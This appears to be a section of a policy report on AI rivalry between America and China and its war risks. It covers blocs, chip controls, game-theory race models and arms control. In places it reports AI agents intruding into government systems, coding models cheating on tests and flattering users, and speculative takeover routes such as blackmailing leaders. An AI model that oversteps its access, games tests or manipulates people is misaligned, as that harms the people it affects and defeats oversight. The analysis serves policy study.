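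Australia never had to make this judgement, because OpenAI had admitted responsibility by the time Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard of the intrusion. The government handled it as a matter between itself and a company. Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. Albanese said the investigation would examine why Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that officials also considered whether someone had broken the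 law and whether to involve the police.

The US Department of Education said it had found no effect on its website or databases, and the country's financial regulator said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information.

These responses are reassuring about incidents between friendly states. OpenAI is American, and the governments were those of America, Australia and Canada. If the same agent had run commands on a Chinese military server during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt an American company's explanation, even a true one. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a similar uncertainty and leaned towards more aggressive measures because of it. The incident channel between America and China could help, but only if the company notices the intrusion and reports it within hours, whereas OpenAI took almost twelve weeks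 to tell Australia.

### Promises about nuclear launch

An intrusion or a false warning would be most dangerous if it could set off nuclear weapons without anyone's approval. Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* describes launch authority as still under human control, and Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep it there. The promises differ in how much they cover.

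| Year | Governments | What should stay with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | America, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| 2024 | America and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | America and China, according to the American treasury secretary | Involvement in military decisions that use AI |

The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was the first of its kind between the two countries. It covers the final decision but not the information that leads to it. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Because he had no authority to launch anything, software could replace an officer in his position without breaching the 2024 statement, and a launch could then rest on a warning that no person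 had questioned. The 2022 wording covers this case because it includes actions critical to informing the decision.

These statements also don't specify how much human control is enough. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is involved in the decision, but can't do much more than trust the machine. The person in control may also be junior. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would let a few officers in a bunker launch its missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed.

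All three are political statements without inspections or penalties. Verifying them would be difficult even if the governments wanted to, because each would have to show the other its most secret software and prove that it had no second version. The promises are still useful because they give officers and officials a reason to object if someone proposes to automate a launch. Neither America nor China loses any security by keeping them as long as its weapons can survive a first strike.

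They also do nothing about AI agents that stray into another country's warning or command systems. A government that found one there could take it for the start of a disarming attack, even if people on both sides still controlled every launch.

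## Observation: are states dividing into AI blocs?

America restricts China's access to its best AI chips, and China restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers need. That makes them rivals, but a bloc also needs members that share technology with each other and withhold it from the other side. As of late 2026, America leads a loose group of this kind in the chip trade. China has no comparable group, though its AI models have spread widely. Many countries deal with both powers.

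### What would count as a division

A division could appear in several layers of the AI industry and of foreign policy, each with its own measurable sign.

| Layer | Sign that blocs are forming | Sign that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Each group buys nearly all its advanced chips from its own members | Sales between the rivals continue |
| Models and cloud services | Countries allow only one side's models and data centres | The same country uses both |
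| Investment | Governments forbid funding of the other side's AI companies | Investors own stakes on both sides |
| Technical standards | Products that meet one side's rules fail the other's | Both sides write and follow the same rules |
| Military cooperation | Allies share AI systems that exclude the rival's technology | Armies buy from either side |
| Diplomatic alignment | Countries vote with their main AI supplier | Votes cut across suppliers |

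The evidence is mixed. An American rule in force since January 2025 forbids some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, a clear sign of division. But America and China both belong to the committee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. In practice, the split in standards is in software, because programs written for Nvidia's chips need reworking before they run well on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

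### From dependence to leverage

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI. TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with authority over any of these steps can stop production. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". America has this power even though it doesn't make most of the chips, because chip factories everywhere rely on American tools and software, and American law restricts what foreign companies may make with them. In 2020 the American government used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

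China's leverage comes from minerals. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Beijing introduced controls on exports to America in December 2024, which many people saw as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. China restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and widened those controls in October. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended many of the measures for a year. It has extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, though exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users.

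Leverage tends to weaken with use, because customers who fear being cut off look for substitutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American chip is worth 10 to a Chinese company if supplies and support continue and 2 if Washington stops them, while a Chinese chip is worth 6. The company should buy Chinese if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 50 per cent. If the Chinese chip improves to 8, that threshold falls to 25 per cent.

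China may already be moving away from American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China can buy under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few orders because the Chinese were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne. He thought they were "probably many years behind". Companies are holding back partly because they fear being cut off, and partly because Chinese regulators have discouraged them from buying Nvidia's products.

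This dependence is most dangerous in Taiwan. TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, and some people argue that this protects the island, because a war that wrecked its factories would hurt everyone. Export controls weaken that protection slightly. If China can't buy the best chips, it has less to lose if the factories are destroyed, and its rivals have more. But China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a war would destroy much more than chips. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. The controls are therefore unlikely to convince Beijing that an invasion would do China little harm.

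### Controls that tighten and loosen

America imposed its first broad limits on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule that came close to dividing countries into blocs. It gave 18 partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to China and Russia. Even these groups did not match America's alliances, since Poland, a NATO member, was subject to the caps. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

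Washington has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales of a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again in the summer. In December Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres tightened controls again. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although export controls are normally the Commerce Department's job. In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

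The United States sells China good chips for a share of the revenue, so it is not running a closed bloc. Still, both administrations have kept the newest chips from China, and the latest rule puts new pressure on other countries. According to Head Topics, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in America are exempt. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre may therefore have to wait for Washington's approval, while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. This makes Malaysia more likely to rent its computing power from companies that Washington can control, though the rule doesn't require it to break with China.

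### The groups around each power

In July 2025 Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. A customer that buys a whole package will find it hard to replace any one part, like the dependent countries in RAND's fictional "Cold War 2". In December 2025 America launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India followed in early 2026. But the declaration does not bind its signatories to exclude China.

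Military cooperation is further along. NATO bought a version of the Maven system in 2025, so America's allies can plan operations with the same software that American forces used against Iran. China and Russia hold joint exercises, but there is no public evidence that they share a comparable system.

America's diplomacy towards its partners is less consistent. American and European officials met in Brussels in late 2026 to compare their views of China for the first time in more than two years, according to Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that at about the same time Trump announced tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China, the European Union, India and 11 other economies. He would be unlikely to impose tariffs on the European Union and India if he wanted them in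 a trading bloc against China.

The main institution China has offered other countries is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that can't afford their own models or resent American licences, but an organisation open to everyone is not a bloc, however much influence China gains by hosting it.

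China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have probably had more effect. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found in November 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of open models over a year, just ahead of American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model a thousand times while another serves a million people from a single copy. Open models give Beijing less leverage than chips give Washington, because China can withhold the next version of a model but can't take back copies already on foreign servers.

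### Countries that deal with both

Singapore has signed Pax Silica, an American declaration, but its national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages. The United States also remains suspicious of Singapore, and in the November rule included it among the countries that need licences for advanced American chips.

The UAE has faced more pressure to choose sides. Its state-linked AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and American companies are now helping it build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Yet in 2025 G42 and a local university released a reasoning model built on Qwen, a Chinese model. The UAE had to take sides over hardware because America can withhold it, but the country could still download Chinese models.

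India belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with America, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. It has banned many Chinese apps since a deadly border clash in 2020, but in January 2025 it announced plans to run the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers.

Votes on AI don't follow the chip trade either. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined America in opposing it, while China and many European governments voted in favour. Many more countries would have voted with America if chip supplies determined their votes.

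### What the trade figures show

Economists measure fragmentation by sorting countries into two hypothetical blocs, often according to their votes at the UN, and comparing trade within the blocs with trade between them. In 2024 Gita Gopinath and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that after Russia invaded Ukraine, trade between the blocs fell about 12 per cent relative to trade within them, and direct investment between the blocs fell about 20 per cent relative to investment within them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found a smaller trade gap of around 4 per cent.

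Trade between blocs can fall relative to trade within them while still growing. If both start at 100 and trade within the blocs rises to 120, a 12 per cent relative fall leaves trade between them at about 106. Direct trade can also fall while dependence continues, because Chinese parts may reach America inside products finished in Vietnam or Mexico. The IMF economists found that such "connector" countries had become more important, and that the division was still small compared with the early Cold War.

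The more recent figures are mixed. China's exports to America fell by a fifth in 2025, a year of steep American tariffs, but its overall trade surplus reached a record of almost $1.2 trillion because it sold more elsewhere. Although AI was dividing one branch of trade, the WTO reported that AI-related goods, including chips and servers, accounted for nearly half of the growth in world trade in the first half of 2025.

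The United States and China are also trying to revive trade in less sensitive goods. A new Board of Trade is discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, and its working group on farming met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). China's trade promotion council counted 73 American companies and organisations at a business summit in Shenzhen that month, more than from any other economy, UDN's *陸貿促會：今年已接待54批美企高管及商界代表訪陸* (2026) reports. The council's job is to promote such ties, and attending a summit doesn't commit a company to anything. Still, these contacts suggest that the two economies aren't cutting themselves off from each other.

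Companies may find it harder to operate in both the United States and China. American officials have warned that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations don't target any country.

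### What AI added to older quarrels

Much of this division began before governments considered AI as important as they do now. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949. Trump first imposed tariffs on China in 2018, and his administration restricted Huawei in 2019, largely over telephone networks. After Russia invaded Ukraine, sanctions cut much of Russia's trade with the West, and the IMF and WTO figures include that lost trade. Even the chip controls of October 2022 came several weeks before the release of ChatGPT, although American officials already cited military AI as a reason for them.

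A better test of AI's contribution would compare trade in AI chips with trade in goods that have little to do with AI, such as furniture or shoes. If trade between the blocs fell equally in both, the older quarrels would probably explain it. If trade in chips fell much further, AI would be a plausible cause. That result still wouldn't prove AI was the cause, because governments also want advanced chips for missiles, codebreaking and telephone networks.

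AI's effect is clearest in policies that would make little sense without it. Washington would have little reason to police who rents computing power in a Malaysian data centre if it cared only about ordinary software. The same is true of the complete AI export packages and much of Pax Silica. Tariffs, NATO and the dispute over Taiwan would make sense without AI. The Taiwan dispute is much older than the AI industry in either America or China, and it continues today. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi raised Taiwan in Shenzhen and that Trump answered that America does not support its independence.

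### When blocs keep the peace and when they endanger it

Clear blocs can prevent wars by making it obvious which attacks would bring in a great power. In a speech in January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive line in Asia that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but North Korea and the Soviet Union evidently underestimated how America would respond. In Europe, where the dividing line was much clearer by the 1960s, neither superpower attacked the other's allies.

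Today's AI groups provide little of this clarity. A country may use American chips and Chinese models and have no defence treaty with either power. It is unclear whether Washington would treat the bombing of an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi as damage to a business or as an attack on a strategic asset.

Blocs can also reduce what states lose by fighting. In the bargaining example from the section on theory, each state lost 0.1 by fighting, which left a range of 0.2 for peaceful agreements. If half of each state's loss came from broken trade, and the blocs had already ended that trade, the range would shrink to 0.1. A smaller misjudgement could then lead to war. However, trade does not guarantee peace. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although they were important customers of each other. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the risk of war depends on the trade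 a state expects in future. A state that depends on imports and expects to lose them may fight while it still can, as Japan did in 1941 after America cut off its oil. On this view, the most dangerous time is while blocs are forming and each new restriction leads states to expect worse.

Allies can drag one another into wars, a risk political scientists call entrapment. Shared military AI could increase this risk. If several allied armies rely on the same software and data, one false warning may reach them all, and each might take the others' alarm as independent confirmation. Rival blocs may also stop telling each other about dangerous failures in their AI systems.

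### Talks between the rivals

Both governments say people should stay in control of AI, but neither wants to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises China's government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears about AI shouldn't hold it back. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. People who fear losing control of AI worry about such systems too, so his approach depends heavily on whether developers could recognise one in time. Beijing also distrusts Washington's motives. On 1 December its commerce ministry said the American rules on chips and overseas computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI, as 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

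VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and sia.ru reports that he rejected a slowdown because he doesn't want America to lose its lead to China. Bessent has justified the lead more defensively, saying it protects America from cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models.

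The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expected these talks to give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American announcement and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

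It is unclear whether this exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but there is no confirmed account of the meeting. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was apparently not the promised round, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

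The incident channel also lacks published details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republishes a Chinese commentary that calls for agreement on what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report it, and what happens if it doesn't. A reporting deadline may be the most useful of these, given OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in.

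China and the United States also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent said the two countries later reached an understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a trade dispute could interrupt it. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December. China cancelled several military dialogues with America after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and the two countries did not agree to restore them until November 2023. If China also cancelled the AI dialogue in a crisis, the two countries would lose it when a stray AI agent was most likely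 to be mistaken for an attack.

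## Models: how rivalry and loss of control raise each other

Loss of control over an AI agent could start a war if a government mistook the agent's actions for an enemy attack. Rivalry can also make loss of control more likely, since a government or company that fears losing a race may spend less time making its systems safe. Most formal work on the subject uses game theory to study this effect of rivalry on safety. Game theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true.

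### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system works safely equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work safely, it causes a disaster for everyone.

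A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. When e is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that expected a winning rival to end its independence would have an e close to 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its system is now 0.01 more likely to fail, so it loses 0.005. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

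The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team can expect 0.25. Both would have got 0.5 if they had kept to complete safety. With n teams, the safety level at which cutting stops is µ/(e × n), or 1 if that is lower. The formulas in the paper give these results for some variations on the example:

| Change to the example | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
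|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Hostility falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability varies twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower hostility between teams always reduces the risk. The risk is also lower when capability matters more for winning than risk-taking does, because a team then gains less by skipping precautions. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

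More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak will gamble, and a team that learns its rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. This seems to count against Kreps's argument that an open race would be safer than a secret one, although complete ignorance is no longer possible because developers already publish their test results. The realistic choice is between partial and full information, and the table shows that either can be safer.

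When everyone's capability is public and hostility is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a larger lead allows more caution. Between states, a large lead might also tempt a rival into preventive war. The model leaves out this danger because a losing team can't attack, steal or negotiate. A policy that widened America's lead over China could therefore reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk of war.

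### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result for two states that must each decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Suppose that AGI is worth 20 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 1. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state 100, whichever of them caused it. For either state:

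- deploying first gives (0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 100) − 1 = −5
- letting the rival deploy first gives −(0.2 × 100) = −20

Each state would rather lose 5 than 20, so both rush to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. The expected loss from a disaster is 20 in both lines, so it does not affect the choice. If a disaster caused a loss of 1,000, the two results would be −185 and −200, and going first would still be better by 15.

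Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes that lead a state to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example, this range runs from 1.25 to about 26. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the range extends to about 251. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states deploy against their own interest. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start it.

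The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that a waiting state is unsure whether its rival will deploy, and that both get 0 if neither does. In the original example, going first is then better only if the rival's chance of deploying is above 25 per cent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 92.5 per cent. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore does encourage restraint when a state has real doubts that its rival will deploy. Tan's model best describes the last stage of a race that neither side believes the other will abandon.

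Deploying first can be the better choice even if the winner does not take everything. If the loser received 30 per cent of the prize, deploying first would give −9.8 and waiting would give −15.2. Waiting would become the better choice only if the loser's share reached about 47 per cent. So even if Fearon is right that AGI would not let one state dominate a nuclear-armed rival, two states that each expected the other to deploy could still rush.

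A state has more reason to rush if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first rises from 15 to 25, or to 115 if a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. The governments and companies most afraid of a disaster may therefore have the strongest reason to race, as long as each considers itself the more careful. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, and might speed it up, unless it led governments to change the rewards. This is a reason to doubt that a serious malfunction would lead to a treaty between America and China, as it does in RAND's "Corked Bottle" scenario.

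Tan proposes two ways to change the rewards. The first is for a developer to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the loss a disaster would cause each side for the developer to take full account of the harm to both, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit might still restrain a company, but no authority could collect one from America or China against its will. The second is for the winner to share the prize. Between states, this runs into the commitment problem, since a winner that had become dominant could refuse to pay.

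### When shared danger favours restraint

An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon gives more reason for hope. As Tan describes it, two states choose between cooperating on safe development and racing. If the advantage of being first outweighs the added danger, each state races whatever the other does. If the danger outweighs the advantage, restraint becomes stable, because a state that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too.

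Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, when a rival could still hold back. In Tan's model the race is under way, and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. Warning both governments about the danger would therefore not be enough. If they want restraint, they would also have to convince each other that it is possible.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models America and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. In the simplest one, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of striking first and powerful new weapons that follow from AGI. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate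 because they can punish cheating later.

The outlook improves only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on preventing AGI's spread, a narrower goal than slowing down and one they could pursue while still racing each other. Such cooperation would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and smaller states but do little about an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory.

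### Corner-cutting in practice

These models assume that competitors give up safety for speed. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI companies already do. He writes that outside experts got a few days to a few weeks to test new AI systems in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held systems back for many months.

Testing may have become faster because companies got better at it. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation but argues that better testing should also have caught more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users of several coding systems, including Anthropic's, reported that the models cheated on programming problems. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies were also releasing more capable models to more people, who would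 find more faults even if testing had not got worse.

He also points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. This resembles the step-by-step cuts to safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, though the policies don't prove that any of the companies has relaxed its safeguards.

There is a similar gap in security against spies. Brundage cites RAND experts who thought the leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against skilled state hackers, although they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Anyone who stole such a system could run it with fewer precautions than its developer had taken.

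Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies competing for customers, many of them against other American companies. It shows that competition can weaken safety, but not how much rivalry between states adds to the effect. Governments may also weaken safety if they reject safety laws for fear of losing the race, as the speaker of the House of Representatives has urged. But they could also strengthen it, because armies have strong reasons to want weapons that reliably follow orders.

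When developers cut testing short, the fault they are most likely to miss is the kind of misalignment that could lead to loss of control. Brundage observes that it is becoming easier to build AI systems that know what people want, but that ensuring they care about it is harder. A system that understands its testers may therefore pass a short test without sharing their goals.

### How smaller wars could add to both dangers

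Kempkey and colleagues study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that fall short of war between great powers. They break down the chance that such conflicts lead to a great-power war in two ways. One uses the general "instability effect" explained in the first section. The other follows a particular war as it grows:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share of escalations that diplomacy defuses)

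Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 60 smaller wars a year. Great powers back opposing sides in 10 per cent of them, 5 per cent of those escalate, and diplomacy defuses 99 per cent of the escalations. That leaves 0.003 great-power wars a year, or about one every 330 years. If diplomacy defuses only 98 per cent, the risk doubles. A small loss of skill or time in managing crises can therefore raise the risk as much as having twice as many smaller wars.

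The paper's most worrying current example is the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships could bring in America through its defence treaty with the Philippines. AI could make it easier for great powers to take part in such conflicts, and autonomous weapons might hit the wrong target. But using proxies can also keep great powers from fighting each other directly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine for eight years, and its confrontation with NATO became far more dangerous when it invaded openly in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that this kind of escalation is somewhat likely to add to the risk of great-power war, though perhaps not by much.

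The two calculations imply different remedies. Governments can reduce the danger from one war by managing that war, but reducing general instability may require arms control or better management of alliances. Even if each of many small wars is unlikely to spread, together they could damage relations between the great powers, for example by giving them places to test AI weapons and learn to fear each other's.

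The paper also describes three routes from smaller wars to loss of control:

- An army under pressure deploys a system before anyone has made it safe.
- A state that has lost many officials or officers gives AI systems wider powers, including access to intelligence and a part in decisions. A misaligned system then has more opportunities to pursue its own goals.
- The confusion of war makes failures harder to notice, to trace to their source and to stop, especially if many different AI systems are interacting.

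Each route has a weakness. Commanders may prefer a reliable weapon to a cleverer one, AI may assist officials without replacing them, and AI monitoring could make failures easier to notice. All three routes require the warring sides to have AI systems capable enough to escape control. Kempkey and colleagues consider this link the most speculative part of their work and do not try to quantify it.

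The last of these conditions is much less of an obstacle in a war between great powers, because America and China develop some of the world's most capable systems themselves. An army that came to distrust such a system mid-war might still keep using it, as the Pentagon's dependence on Claude during the war with Iran suggests.

### From loss of control to war

The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 suggest that a runaway system could be hard to tell from an enemy's hackers. The same confusion could arise outside computer networks. In their introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors note that sabotage and assassinations, like cyberattacks, might stay covert, and that an AI system might be responsible for these too.

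An attack is also possible when nobody mistakes the source. If a government believes that its rival is about to lose control of a dangerous system, it may want to destroy the system before that happens. It would have this motive even if it trusted the rival's intentions, so assurances of restraint would not remove it. Evidence that the rival could still shut the system down might help, but only if the rival was willing to share it.

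A misaligned system might also exploit hostility between states. A passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* lists ways a highly intelligent system could seize control, such as blackmailing the leaders of major powers, promising them future power, or getting people under its influence to use weapons of mass destruction. According to the passage, these routes are speculative and no AI system of its time could follow them.

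Rivalry would make this kind of manipulation easier. A leader who fears defeat has more reason to accept an AI system's offer of a decisive weapon, and two governments that don't talk to each other can't discover that a system has told them different things. But a system seeking power would not necessarily try to start a war, because war could destroy the data centres and power stations it needs. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems gain control through a peace agreement.

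Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe human agency and stability between rivals as interdependent. In their account, people need to keep meaningful influence in a world with AI, and they can build the arrangements for this only if competing powers remain stable enough. If the two depend on each other, a failure in either can spread to the other. Suppose one serious AI incident increases mistrust and haste enough to cause, on average, 0.4 further incidents, and each of those does the same. The average total, including the first incident, is then 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. If each incident caused one or more further incidents, the total would keep growing until something else stopped it.

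These numbers are invented, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. An incident might instead frighten both governments into sharing information, which would make the next one less likely. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted China's help as soon as they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. The effect therefore depends partly on how quickly a government can learn what caused an incident.

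### Agreements that are hard to check

The models suggest that both sides could gain by agreeing to be more careful, if each could check on the other. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so an inspector can't tell them apart from outside. AI is also part of so many systems that an inspector who examined the code and training data would learn military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

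Brundage is more optimistic because training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. If inspectors know how many chips a country has, they can ask it to account for what each one is used for. Suppose a country has a million chips and can account for 950,000. How much the other 50,000 matter depends on whether they are enough to train a dangerous system.

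Brundage accepts that observers probably can't tell from the outside whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. He hopes special hardware could confirm some facts about a system without revealing the rest. For now, his method is therefore better suited to a limit on total computing than to a rule about its purpose. Such a limit could slow a race, but it would not show whether a developer had taken enough care with a system below the limit.

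Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI in general. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards, which might require military systems to carry a hidden digital mark, run on distinct hardware or give reasons that people can follow. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply advanced military AI to countries that did not comply. There is a precedent for making similar technologies easier to tell apart. The United States and the Soviet Union once deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in remote underground silos and still launched space rockets from above ground.

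Companies might join the cartel because governments are large customers, and a company outside it could lose their business. Vaynman and Volpe compare this to the American chemical industry, which faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it was shut out of markets under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A mark can show that a system is military, but an unmarked system could be military too, so the cartel would still need intrusive audits to catch cheats. The cartel would also do little about a company that loses control of a civilian model. The OpenAI agents that entered government websites in 2026, for example, would not have carried a military mark. And if the cartel included only America and its allies, China might see it as another hostile bloc.

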